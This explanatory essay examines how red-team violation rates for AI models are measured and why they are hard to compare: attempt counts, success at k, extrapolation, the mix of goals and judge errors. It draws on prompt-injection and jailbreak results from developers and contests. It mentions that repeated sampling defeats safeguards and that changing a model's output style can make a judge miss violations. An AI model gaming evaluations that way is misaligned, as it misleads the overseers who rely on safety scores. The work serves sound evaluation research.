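# Comparing Red-Team Violation Rates Across AI Safety Studies and Developers

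## What a violation rate measures

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately attacking it to find out how it fails. Testers act as someone who wants the system to do something it should refuse, such as giving instructions for a weapon or passing a user's files to a stranger. They often summarise the results as a violation rate, the percentage of trials in which the attack produced the forbidden behaviour. Research papers mostly call this the attack success rate (ASR). Developers publish these rates in system cards, which report a model's safety tests at release, and readers use the rates to rank models.

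A violation rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark tests prompt injection, an attack hidden in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. One strong attack got through 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts the attacker succeeded 33.6% of the time, and with a hundred, 63%. If two reports gave the 4.7% and 63% rates without the model's name or the number of attempts, a reader could mistake them for rates from two models, one about thirteen times easier to break than the other.

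### Finding failures and measuring them

In cybersecurity, a red team imitates a realistic attack on a computer system to look for its weak points. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, applies the idea to AI. It defines red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a field without consensus on the scope of red teaming, its structure or the criteria for assessing it.

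Violation rates are hard to compare partly because people red-team for different reasons. Some want to find failures. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists four purposes: discovering new risks, testing whether safeguards hold, bringing in outside expertise, and getting an independent view. None of these requires a percentage. When testers of GPT-4o's speech feature noticed that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, OpenAI could act on the finding however often it happened.

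One of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues on Microsoft's red team (2025), is that red teaming "is not safety benchmarking". They argue that a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, while a new capability may bring harms that nobody has defined. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the main objective of red teaming is coverage, meaning a full view of a system's "harm surface". A violation rate is a poor guide to coverage. A 1% rate could mean that one request in a hundred always works, or that every request works once in a hundred tries, and these need different fixes.

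The other reason to red-team is to score a model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 evaluate harm by attack success rate. Developers rank models this way too. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark.

Finding failures can help developers measure them. When Microsoft was building Bing Chat, more than 50 of its experts attacked the product in weekly sprints. According to the Forum, this work did not replace measurement at scale, but the examples it produced seeded the measurement datasets. OpenAI similarly used red teamers' prompts to seed automated tests of its image generator, DALL-E 3.

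A tester searching for failures drops the approaches that don't work and, after a success, tries ten variations to see how far the failure extends. The share of successes in the tester's raw log therefore depends on those decisions as much as on the model. That share can be calculated, but it would be odd to publish it as a violation rate.

### What the number depends on

Kaur (2026) states in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of the model. The rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking, and with what means) and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. In practice, it helps to divide these factors more finely.

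- The target and its settings. A model with its safeguards on and the same model without them are different targets. VentureBeat reports that a prompt-injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Where the model was operating a graphical interface, with extended thinking switched on, attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.
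- The goals. A goal is one harmful outcome that the attacker tries to obtain, usually written as a request. Some requests are far easier to get past a model than others.
- The judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a violation. When one of its GPT-5.2 models scored worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader.
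- The attacker. The Forum's brief warns that the results of manual testing vary with the creativity of the person doing it.
- The effort budget: the time, queries, money and people that the attacker may spend.
- The incentives. Ahmad and colleagues mention public contests with prizes as well as recruited experts, and someone who collects money for each new break has a reason to carry on that a volunteer may lack.
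- The unit. One "attempt" may be a message, a conversation or an agent's whole run, and the denominator may count attempts or goals.
- The stopping rule. A team that stops at its first success and a team that always spends its full budget can report different rates for one model.

The choice of goals can change a model's violation rate even when the model stays the same. For the same GPT-5.2 test, OpenAI started from StrongReject, a public set of harmful requests, and removed those that all its models, including older ones, had consistently handled safely. It did this because nearly every model passed, so the full set hardly separated them. As an invented example, suppose a model fails on 30 of 300 requests, a violation rate of 10%. Removing 200 requests that no model ever fails raises the rate to 30 out of 100, or 30%. Someone who compares that figure with another laboratory's result on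 the full set could see a threefold difference even if the two models were equally easy to attack.

Several of these factors often change together. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and on an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks, in which the instructions arrive inside emails, webpages or files. The second rate is about 75 times the first. Both figures come from OpenAI and cover one model, and neither is the probability that an attacker will breach a product in use.

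### Estimates and estimands

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account so far of what a violation rate measures. It draws on statistics and on measurement theory from the social sciences.

One example is a clinical trial in which researchers assign patients at random to a new treatment or the standard one. After three years, 65% of the first group and 40% of the second are alive. The first group's higher survival rate is a description of these patients, and nobody can dispute it. The claim that the treatment would also help other patients is an inference from the trial to a wider population. The claim that the treatment is *better* is an evaluation, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right thing to care about, given side effects and perhaps cost.

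If 65% of the patients in a study survive for three years, statisticians call that figure an estimate. The estimand is the three-year survival rate in the whole population of patients. A violation rate is also an estimate, and problems arise when nobody has specified its estimand.

For Chouldechova and colleagues, the estimand follows from a threat model with three parts. The first is a success criterion, *s*, which settles exactly which answers count as violations. The second is a distribution of goals, *D*: the kinds of harmful request that matter, and how often each occurs. The third, *C*, covers the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's resources, information and constraints. In the simplest case, where the attacker sends each request once, the estimand is

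α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*P*); *P*) = 1 ]

Here *L* is the target system, *P* is a request drawn at random from *D*, and *L*(*P*) is the system's answer. The criterion *s* equals 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. So α is the probability that a request of the relevant kind, under the stated conditions, gets a forbidden answer.

Testers cannot observe α. They have no access to every request in *D*, and usually none to *s* either, which the paper treats as an ideal referee. (Where a company has a written policy, *s* is roughly what an expert in that policy would rule.) Instead they assemble a list of *n* requests, send them to the system, let a judge *J* score the answers, and report the average:

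ASR = (1/*n*) Σ *J*(*L*(*P*ᵢ); *P*ᵢ)

A violation rate can be a poor measure of safety for two reasons. The list and the judge may be bad stand-ins for *D* and *s*, which is measurement error, or the threat model itself may have little to do with safety. The paper's example of the second problem is a criterion that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a violation, which testers could measure almost perfectly without learning anything about safety.

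### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two conditions are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of two violation rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands must be worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate must estimate its own estimand well.

Suppose the researchers in the trial had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. This comparison favors the new treatment, because everyone alive after three years was also alive after two. If the new drug made no difference and 26% of the surviving patients in each group died every year, about 55% of the treated group would be alive at two years and about 41% of the control group at three. The drug would appear to save 14 patients in every 100. Recruiting more patients would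 make both percentages more precise but would not remove this bias.

Red-team studies often compare violation rates that measure different quantities, which no competent medical journal would accept. One study compared the best of 392 responses per request under its own method with a single response under a rival method. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 also measure different quantities, since one is the rate of success within one attempt and the other is the rate within a hundred. Confidence intervals do not correct for this because they only describe sampling error.

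A comparison can also be incoherent within a single test. Evaluators often report that a model is weaker on one category of harm than on another, such as crime versus adult content. Unless the requests in the two categories were matched for difficulty, the difference may arise because one category's requests were harder. The comparison does make sense if both sets of requests reflect what harmful users of a deployed product actually send. The difference then describes how the product behaves in use, which is a narrower claim than saying that the model is inherently weaker on one kind of harm.

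A violation rate can also lack validity because of the test requests or the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a large 2024 evaluation by Chu and colleagues, which used 160 requests that were supposed to violate providers' usage policies. Even with no attack applied, the models were scored as failing on between 31% and 52% of them. One of the requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, complying with one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those rates are weak evidence of how readily the models break the policy. If the judge errs more often on one model's answers than on another's, two equally safe models will get different violation rates.

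A benchmark of truly harmful requests may still be the wrong basis for a claim about a deployed product. Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The benchmark requests had a textual similarity score of 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. Kaur interprets this result cautiously because most of those users were not attacking anything, and no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist. Still, applying a benchmark rate to a deployed product requires an extra assumption that needs to be defended.

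Running the same test does not guarantee that violation rates are comparable, and it is not strictly necessary. If a developer's training data has come to include the benchmark, rerunning it on a new version of the model no longer measures what it did on the old one. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and in French, but the results can still be comparable if both follow one definition of toxic speech.

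Comparisons within one organisation are most likely to meet the first condition. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models were tested under the same conditions, the two estimands match, but the measurements might still not be valid. For instance, if the testers had collected their jailbreaks by attacking the older model, that model would do worse for this reason alone.

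*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, an earlier workshop paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024), held that attack success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later paper is more useful because it sets out what would make a comparison sound. Kaur accepts the criticisms but rejects the conclusion some people draw from them, that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. An evaluation supports some specific claims and not others, and Kaur holds that testers can work out which before they run it. That seems right and broadly fits the framework, because a rate with a stated estimand is evidence about that estimand even when there is no second rate to compare it with.

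None of this applies to red teaming that only looks for examples. Chouldechova and colleagues say that not all red teaming can or should end in a measurement. Much of it serves as an "existence proof", showing that a system can misbehave in a way its makers had not thought of. One failure that others can reproduce is enough to show this, without a denominator.

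## Counting attempts: what goes in the denominator

Gray Swan ran a public red-teaming contest called Hazard Hunt from November 16 to 27, 2026. Participants sent 5.7 million messages to AI models and broke them 157,308 times, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the firm's public record of its safety tests. That is a violation rate of 2.8% per message. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) achieved at least one break. Participants broke all 24 models that Gray Swan ranked (100%), though the firm counts 26 as tested. The hardest to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed on 0.3% of messages, and the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, failed on 11.4%.

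All of these percentages are correct, but none can be calculated from another. The average participant sent about 1,260 messages. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent only 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break. Yet 74% of participants never achieved one, while those who did averaged 133 each. Many people may have sent a few messages and left, and the others surely differed in skill and in which models they attacked, but the average rate per message doesn't show these differences.

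### What counts as one attempt

Gray Swan treats each user message in Hazard Hunt as an attempt. Messages are easy to count, but counting them makes attacks that take many messages look weak. Suppose an attacker always succeeds, but needs nine harmless messages of setup before the tenth produces a violation. The violation rate is 10% per message and 100% per conversation. If Hazard Hunt's conversations had averaged five messages, with at most one violation in each, the contest's 2.8% rate per message would have been about 14% per conversation.

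With AI agents, an attempt is usually one run of a task, so testers must decide whether to count attacks that the agent never encountered. In a browser test, Anthropic plants malicious instructions in web pages and counts only the ones that the model viewed, because different models take different routes through a site. This is a sensible way to measure how well a model resists the attacks it encounters, but it leaves out any protection an agent gets from not opening a malicious page.

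Counting scenarios instead of attempts changes the results of the same browser test. Anthropic's attacker wrote ten different attacks for each of 389 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, 6.40% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 18.77% of scenarios. For the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 0.29% and 2.06%. Depending on whether they count attempts or scenarios, readers of the same runs will conclude that the newer model is 22 times or nine times harder to break.

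When participants are the unit, the rate depends on who counts as having taken part. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest with 504 registrants, of whom 217 played. The final challenge was completed by 34.1% of active players, or 74 people, which is under 15% of everyone who registered.

Selecting attacks also changes the denominator. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a month-long contest in which red teamers made 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks on agents built from 22 models. A little over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%. The organisers then built a benchmark from the contest's data, and its attacks succeeded against nearly 100% of the agents and policies tested. The rate rose because the attacks were selected, not because the agents had become weaker. The 3.3% counts every attempt, including weak attacks, most of which were left out of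 the benchmark.

The best unit depends on the threat. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign that hits millions of users once each with a state that runs thousands of variations against one target. For the campaign, the rate per attempt is roughly the right measure, since it gives the expected number of victims. The state needs to succeed only once, so its chance of ever succeeding is a better guide.

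### Success at k

Success at k is the share of goals that an attacker achieves at least once in k attempts. Anthropic uses this measure when it gives an attacker 200 attempts at each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that calling this an "attack success rate" is misleading, because it is a fraction of goals and most of the attacks may have failed.

The formula is simple if every attempt at a goal has the same probability of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The attacker succeeds in every other case, so

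*S*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt. An attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and about a 98% chance in 400, even though the chance per attempt stays at 1%.

A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If the judge wrongly marks a fraction *f* of harmless answers as violations, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. A judge with a 1% false positive rate would report 63% success at 100 attempts against a model that never broke a rule.

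Testers who have already run more than *k* attempts per goal don't need to assume a value of *p*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, use an exact count. If *c* of *m* logged attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* of them contains at least one success is

1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. With five successes in 100 attempts, this gives 41.6% for ten attempts. Averaging the result over all goals gives success at *k* for the whole test.

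That average describes an attacker's prospects only if the attempts differ. Zhang and colleagues found that, in an early version of their experiment, one attack always sent identical text to a model whose settings removed nearly all randomness from its answers, so its hundred attempts were in effect one attempt repeated. Reading the logs would not have revealed the problem, because every logged response was genuine. They reran everything and now recommend checking how many of the responses to each goal are distinct. A low number is a reason to look closer but not proof of an error, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same canned refusal each time.

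### The best of 392 against one

An early jailbreak paper by Huang and colleagues shows how misleading a comparison can be when the number of attempts differs. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for a leading rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues reconstructed how the team had obtained each number. The new method varied the settings that control how a model picks its words. It drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. The rival method refined its prompt over 500 steps, and the team then generated one response from the final prompt. So 0.89 is close to a success rate with 392 attempts per request, while 0.31 is a success rate with one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response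 would yield at least one success in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

The rival may still have been the weaker method, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have been to try 392 of the 500 prompts the rival produced along the way.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much an attacker could gain from repetition alone. They used the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' evaluation, in which the smaller Llama 2 model had failed on 31% with one response per request and no attack. They sent the same plain requests to that model 50 times each, at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choice is). At least one response counted as a violation for 83% of requests. In the original evaluation, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88%, also with about 50 tries per request, and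 most of the others had scored below 60%.

The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, and many of the 160 requests were fairly harmless. Llama 2 is also a very old model, and nobody should expect current models to comply so easily. The baseline is still useful. Researchers who claim that a jailbreak works because it succeeded within 50 attempts should show that it does better than sending the plain request 50 times.

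### Why the average is not enough

The formula for success at *k* assumes that every goal has the same *p*. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 goals and have the same average success rate of 1% per attempt. With the first model, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever the goal. After 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker can expect to have achieved about 63 of them. With the second model, attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 99 always fail, so success at 100 is still 1%.

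When goals differ, the correct formula is

*S*(*k*) = 1 − average of (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*

where *pᵢ* is the success probability for goal *i* and the average runs over all goals. This can never exceed the result of putting the average *p* into the simple formula. The reason is that (1 − *p*)^*k* is a convex function of *p*, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. So if attempts at each goal are independent and equally likely to succeed, the simple formula gives a ceiling. How far the truth lies below the ceiling depends on how much the goals differ.

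In Anthropic's browser test, 6.40% of attempts succeeded, with ten attempts per scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 48% of scenarios would have had at least one success. The observed figure was 18.77%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of scenarios.

Chouldechova and colleagues sampled responses to 100 requests at different temperatures, which changed how much success rates varied between requests but barely changed the average. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance of success to others that had been practically hopeless. That small chance hardly affects the average, but it becomes large over 49 attempts.

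The rate per attempt can be a poor guide to which of two defences is better. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on Google's Gemma-2-9B, with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. One stopped 99.8% of attempts and the other 95.6%. The second let through about 20 times as many attempts, yet the attacker achieved 12 goals against the first and 10 against the second. The first defence is clearly better against a single attempt, but the two are about equally good against an attacker who can try each goal 100 times.

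Similarly, in Anthropic's computer-use test, attackers broke Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 41.8% of single attempts with extended thinking and 19.0% without it. At 200 attempts, the success rate was 92.9% in both settings.

The success rate at 200 attempts can also be based on very few goals. Every 200-attempt rate in Anthropic's computer-use results is a multiple of one fourteenth, as it would be if the test had 14 goals. In that case, one more successful goal raises the rate by about seven points, no matter how many attempts the attacker made. This would explain an odd result in the Anthropic system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Adding safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 lowered its single-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1% but raised its 200-attempt rate from 85.7% to 92.9%. With 14 goals, that increase is a single goal, from 12 to 13.

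### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

The Decoder reported success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, which are convenient for testing these formulas. The rates appear in a chart from Anthropic's launch announcement. Willison (2025) transcribed them, along with the figures for four other models, in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*.

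According to the system card, these three figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which tests tool-using agents with attacks that had already worked on several models. VentureBeat labels them as coding results, but Anthropic tested coding separately, with an adaptive attacker, and Opus 4.5 did much better on that test. With extended thinking, 0.3% of single attempts succeeded, and the attacker achieved 10.0% of goals within 200 attempts. VentureBeat's label therefore makes the model look far easier to hijack while coding than Anthropic found it to be.

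Reported rates for the same model can differ even when the benchmark name and the number of attempts match. Anthropic reported a rate of 63.0% for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts on ART in the launch chart, but 16.5% in its later system card for Opus 4.6. The later figure covers only indirect attacks, and Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors since the launch. The launch figure seems to come from a wider set that also included direct attacks and jailbreaks.

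If every goal in the launch figures had the same 4.7% chance of success per attempt, success would be 38% at ten attempts, a little above the reported 33.6%, and 99% at a hundred, far above the reported 63.0%. A success rate of 63% at a hundred attempts would require a chance of only 1% per attempt.

A common way to allow for differences between goals is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that the goals' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The average probability is *a*/(*a* + *b*). For a given average, smaller values of *a* and *b* mean that goals differ more. Success at *k* is then

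*S*(*k*) = 1 − [*b*/(*a* + *b*)] × [(*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1)] × … × [(*b* + *k* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *k* − 1)]

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier attempts failed. The factors rise towards 1 because attackers achieve the easy goals early, so the goals that remain after 50 attempts are mostly hard ones.

The statistical model has two parameters, so it can match any AI model's reported rates at 1 and 10 attempts in the launch chart. The reported rate at 100 attempts then tests its prediction.

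| Model (thinking mode) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 10 attempts, if all goals were alike | 100 attempts | 100 attempts, beta-binomial prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 85% |

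The beta-binomial predictions improve on the simple formula, which gives more than 99% at 100 attempts for all five models. They are fairly close for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but they are too high in every row, by 22 points for Opus 4.5. Fitting the beta-binomial to Opus 4.5's results at 1 and 100 attempts instead doesn't work either, because it then predicts between 27% and 28% at ten attempts, about six points too low.

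A cruder assumption fits Opus 4.5 almost perfectly. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding on 63% of goals and no chance on the other 37%, the predicted success rates are 4.7%, 34% and 63% at one, ten and 100 attempts. Some goals may have been out of reach of the attacks in the benchmark, which is plausible if Gray Swan drew on a fixed pool of them. But three data points are very little evidence for a model with two adjustable parameters, and the same assumption fits Gemini 3 Pro noticeably worse, predicting 71% at ten attempts against the reported 60.7%.

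The choice of curve matters a great deal beyond 100 attempts. The beta-binomial curve that matches Opus 4.5's rates at 1 and 100 attempts reaches about 84% at 1,000. But if attacks never succeed on 37% of the goals, the rate stays at 63% no matter how many more attempts are made. The published averages are consistent with both possibilities.

A log of results for each goal could show whether the beta-binomial curve or the cruder assumption fits better. Under the beta-binomial curve, attacks would have succeeded exactly once in 100 attempts on about one goal in eight. Under the cruder assumption, there would be almost no such goals, because most goals that could be achieved at all would have been achieved several times. Gray Swan could check this in minutes, and so could outsiders if developers published the number of successes for each goal alongside the average.

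### Extrapolating to more attempts

Testing each goal 1,000 times is expensive, so there is an obvious temptation to test it 100 times and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, provide the best case for doing so. They fit the beta-binomial model to the number of successes for each goal, and then use the fact that for large *k* the share of goals still standing shrinks in proportion to *k* raised to the power −*a*. If *n* is the number of attempts already made at each goal, the prediction for a larger number *k* is

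*S*(*k*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n*/*k*)^*a*

If *a* is 0.37, about 43% of the unachieved goals remain unachieved after each tenfold increase in attempts. If *a* is 1, only 10% do. The parameter therefore determines how quickly repeated attempts raise the success rate, and it depends on how many goals have success probabilities close to zero.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another at the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on one attempt would have been wrong for fifteen.

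Their success doesn't conflict with the poor predictions for Opus 4.5 above. Those predictions start from two published averages, whereas Feng and colleagues had a separate count for every goal, which shows far more about how the goals differ. They had also measured success at 100 attempts directly and extrapolated from there.

Earlier work by Hughes and colleagues found that success seems to follow a power law in the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that it does not follow one cleanly, and that the departures are consistent with the limited size of the datasets. We should expect this from any finite list of goals that can all eventually be achieved. Once the attacker has made enough attempts to have a good chance at the hardest goal, the remaining failures decline exponentially. The far end of the curve then depends on the few hardest goals that happened to be on the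 list.

It also distinguishes between varying the prompt and drawing more responses to the same prompt. Success grows at different rates in the two cases, so a thousand rewordings with one response each are not equivalent to ten rewordings with a hundred responses each, although a report could call either 1,000 attempts.

On this evidence, a tenfold extrapolation is defensible if testers have recorded results for each goal, have a good number of goals, and keep the goals, attacker, target and judge the same. Feng and colleagues say that their fitted parameters are specific to the chosen requests and set-up, and may change if the requests do. It would also be wise to test the curve on held-out data first, for instance by fitting it to the first 20 attempts and checking whether it predicts the result at 100. If it doesn't, it shouldn't be extended to 1,000.

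Two problems get worse the further one extrapolates. First, after 100 failed attempts at a goal, it is hard to tell whether the chance of success per attempt is zero or one in a thousand. If it is one in a thousand, there is a 59% chance of at least one success in the next 900 attempts. Second, the judge makes errors, and even a false positive rate of one in a thousand gives a 63% chance of at least one false success over 1,000 attempts. Someone needs to check the successes on which the curve depends, particularly for goals with only one recorded success.

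Results from adaptive attackers are even harder to extrapolate to more attempts. Feng and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, but an attacker who learns from refusals may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first, or may use up the best ideas early and do worse. Anthropic's figures at 200 attempts come from an adaptive attacker, so there is no sound way to calculate from them what that attacker would have achieved in 2,000.

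## Deciding what counts as a violation

The requests in a test and the judge that scores the answers can both bias a violation rate, however many attempts the testers make.

### Requests that break no policy

Chouldechova and colleagues audited 160 requests meant to cover 16 kinds of policy violation, with ten requests for each. Even without an attack, failure rates in some categories, including adult content and disclosure of AI use, reached 80% to 94%. The wording of the requests suggests that these rates were high because the requests didn't break the developers' rules, not because the models ignored those rules. One request was for an explanation of how the subscription model of adult websites works, and another was about how people who make adult content manage their online presence.

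In the political category, the most common fault was phrasing a request as a question about whether the model *could* do something instead of telling it to do it. When asked whether it could generate policy proposals for a candidate, Llama 3 replied with a request for more details, which breaks no rule. When asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, it produced a template with blanks for the name and office. OpenAI's policy at the time forbade campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups, but also "facilitating" political campaigning. It is arguable whether generic advice facilitates campaigning, which is partly why so many of the ten requests were borderline.

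If a test counts every answer as a violation, harmless requests can obscure the failures that matter. Suppose that 40% of a test's requests are harmless, and that a model answers all of these but only 5% of the harmful ones. Its violation rate is 43%. Halving the failures on harmful requests lowers the rate only to 41.5%, whereas making the model refuse the harmless requests lowers it to 3%, even though the model becomes less useful and no safer.

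Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) took more care over this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the safety research group FAR.AI. For half of their 360 goals, they avoided requests that are harmful only because the user states a bad intention, since an attacker can leave the intention out. Two outside experts rated each of these goals on whether it was technically sensible, harmful beyond ordinary dual use, and possible to reword innocently. The experts still disagreed on some chemistry and explosives goals, where the same procedures have industrial uses. The team also checked that models refused nearly all of those goals without a jailbreak.

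### The mix of goals

Even if every request is truly harmful, the proportions of different kinds affect the overall rate. In this invented example, two models keep the same failure rates on fraud and weapons requests while the mix changes:

| | Fraud requests | Weapons requests | Overall, 80% fraud | Overall, 80% weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| Model B | 20% | 15% | 19% | 16% |

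Model B looks safer on the first mix of requests and Model A on the second. More testing can't settle which ranking is right, because the answer depends on which requests the reader cares about.

If testers publish the rate for each category, readers can apply their own weights. They can also reweight two laboratories' results to the same mix of categories, much as epidemiologists adjust death rates for age before comparing countries. The comparison works only if the categories mean the same thing in both tests and contain equally difficult requests.

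FAR.AI's results for two versions of Grok show that this is a practical problem. With an expert choosing the attacks, the testers found ten jailbreaks that worked on most biology requests against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many such jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Grok 4.5 could therefore count as an improvement for someone worried mainly about biological weapons, but not for someone worried about explosives.

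### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If α is the true violation rate, flagged violations make up TPR × α of all outputs, and wrongly flagged harmless outputs make up FPR × (1 − α). The expected observed rate, *r*, is the sum:

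*r* = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are violations, and the judge flags 80% of them and 5% of the harmless answers. It flags 80 violations and 45 harmless answers, so the observed violation rate is 12.5% instead of 10%, and more than a third of the flagged answers are harmless.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true violation rate of 50%, scored by a judge that correctly labels 80% of each system's outputs. The observed rate is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's violations and flags 16% of its harmless outputs, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, since it is the same for both systems.

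Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as a violation but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, the jailbreak success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT, which reversed the ranking.

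In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of a model's outputs could raise a judge's miss rate by as much as 0.24 on the same dataset. For a system that truly fails 20% of the time, an increase that large would lower the observed violation rate by almost five percentage points. A developer could therefore make a model appear safer by changing how it writes.

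### FAR.AI's validation of its judge

Chouldechova and colleagues complain that jailbreak studies rarely report how well their judge performs on each target model, but FAR.AI does. Its judge uses GPT-5.4-mini to give each response three scores between 0 and 1: how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and what share of a list of harmful details it contains. A response counts as a violation only if it reaches 0.75 on each of the first two and 0.5 on the third.

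Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. They then took a second, blind look at the 84 cases where their labels disagreed with the judge. The final error rates were:

| Responses | Harmless responses flagged | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 of 354 (2.3%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |
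| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | no violations in sample |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 (0%) | no violations in sample |
| Biological | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 60 (33.3%) |
| Chemical | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 8 of 42 (19.0%) |
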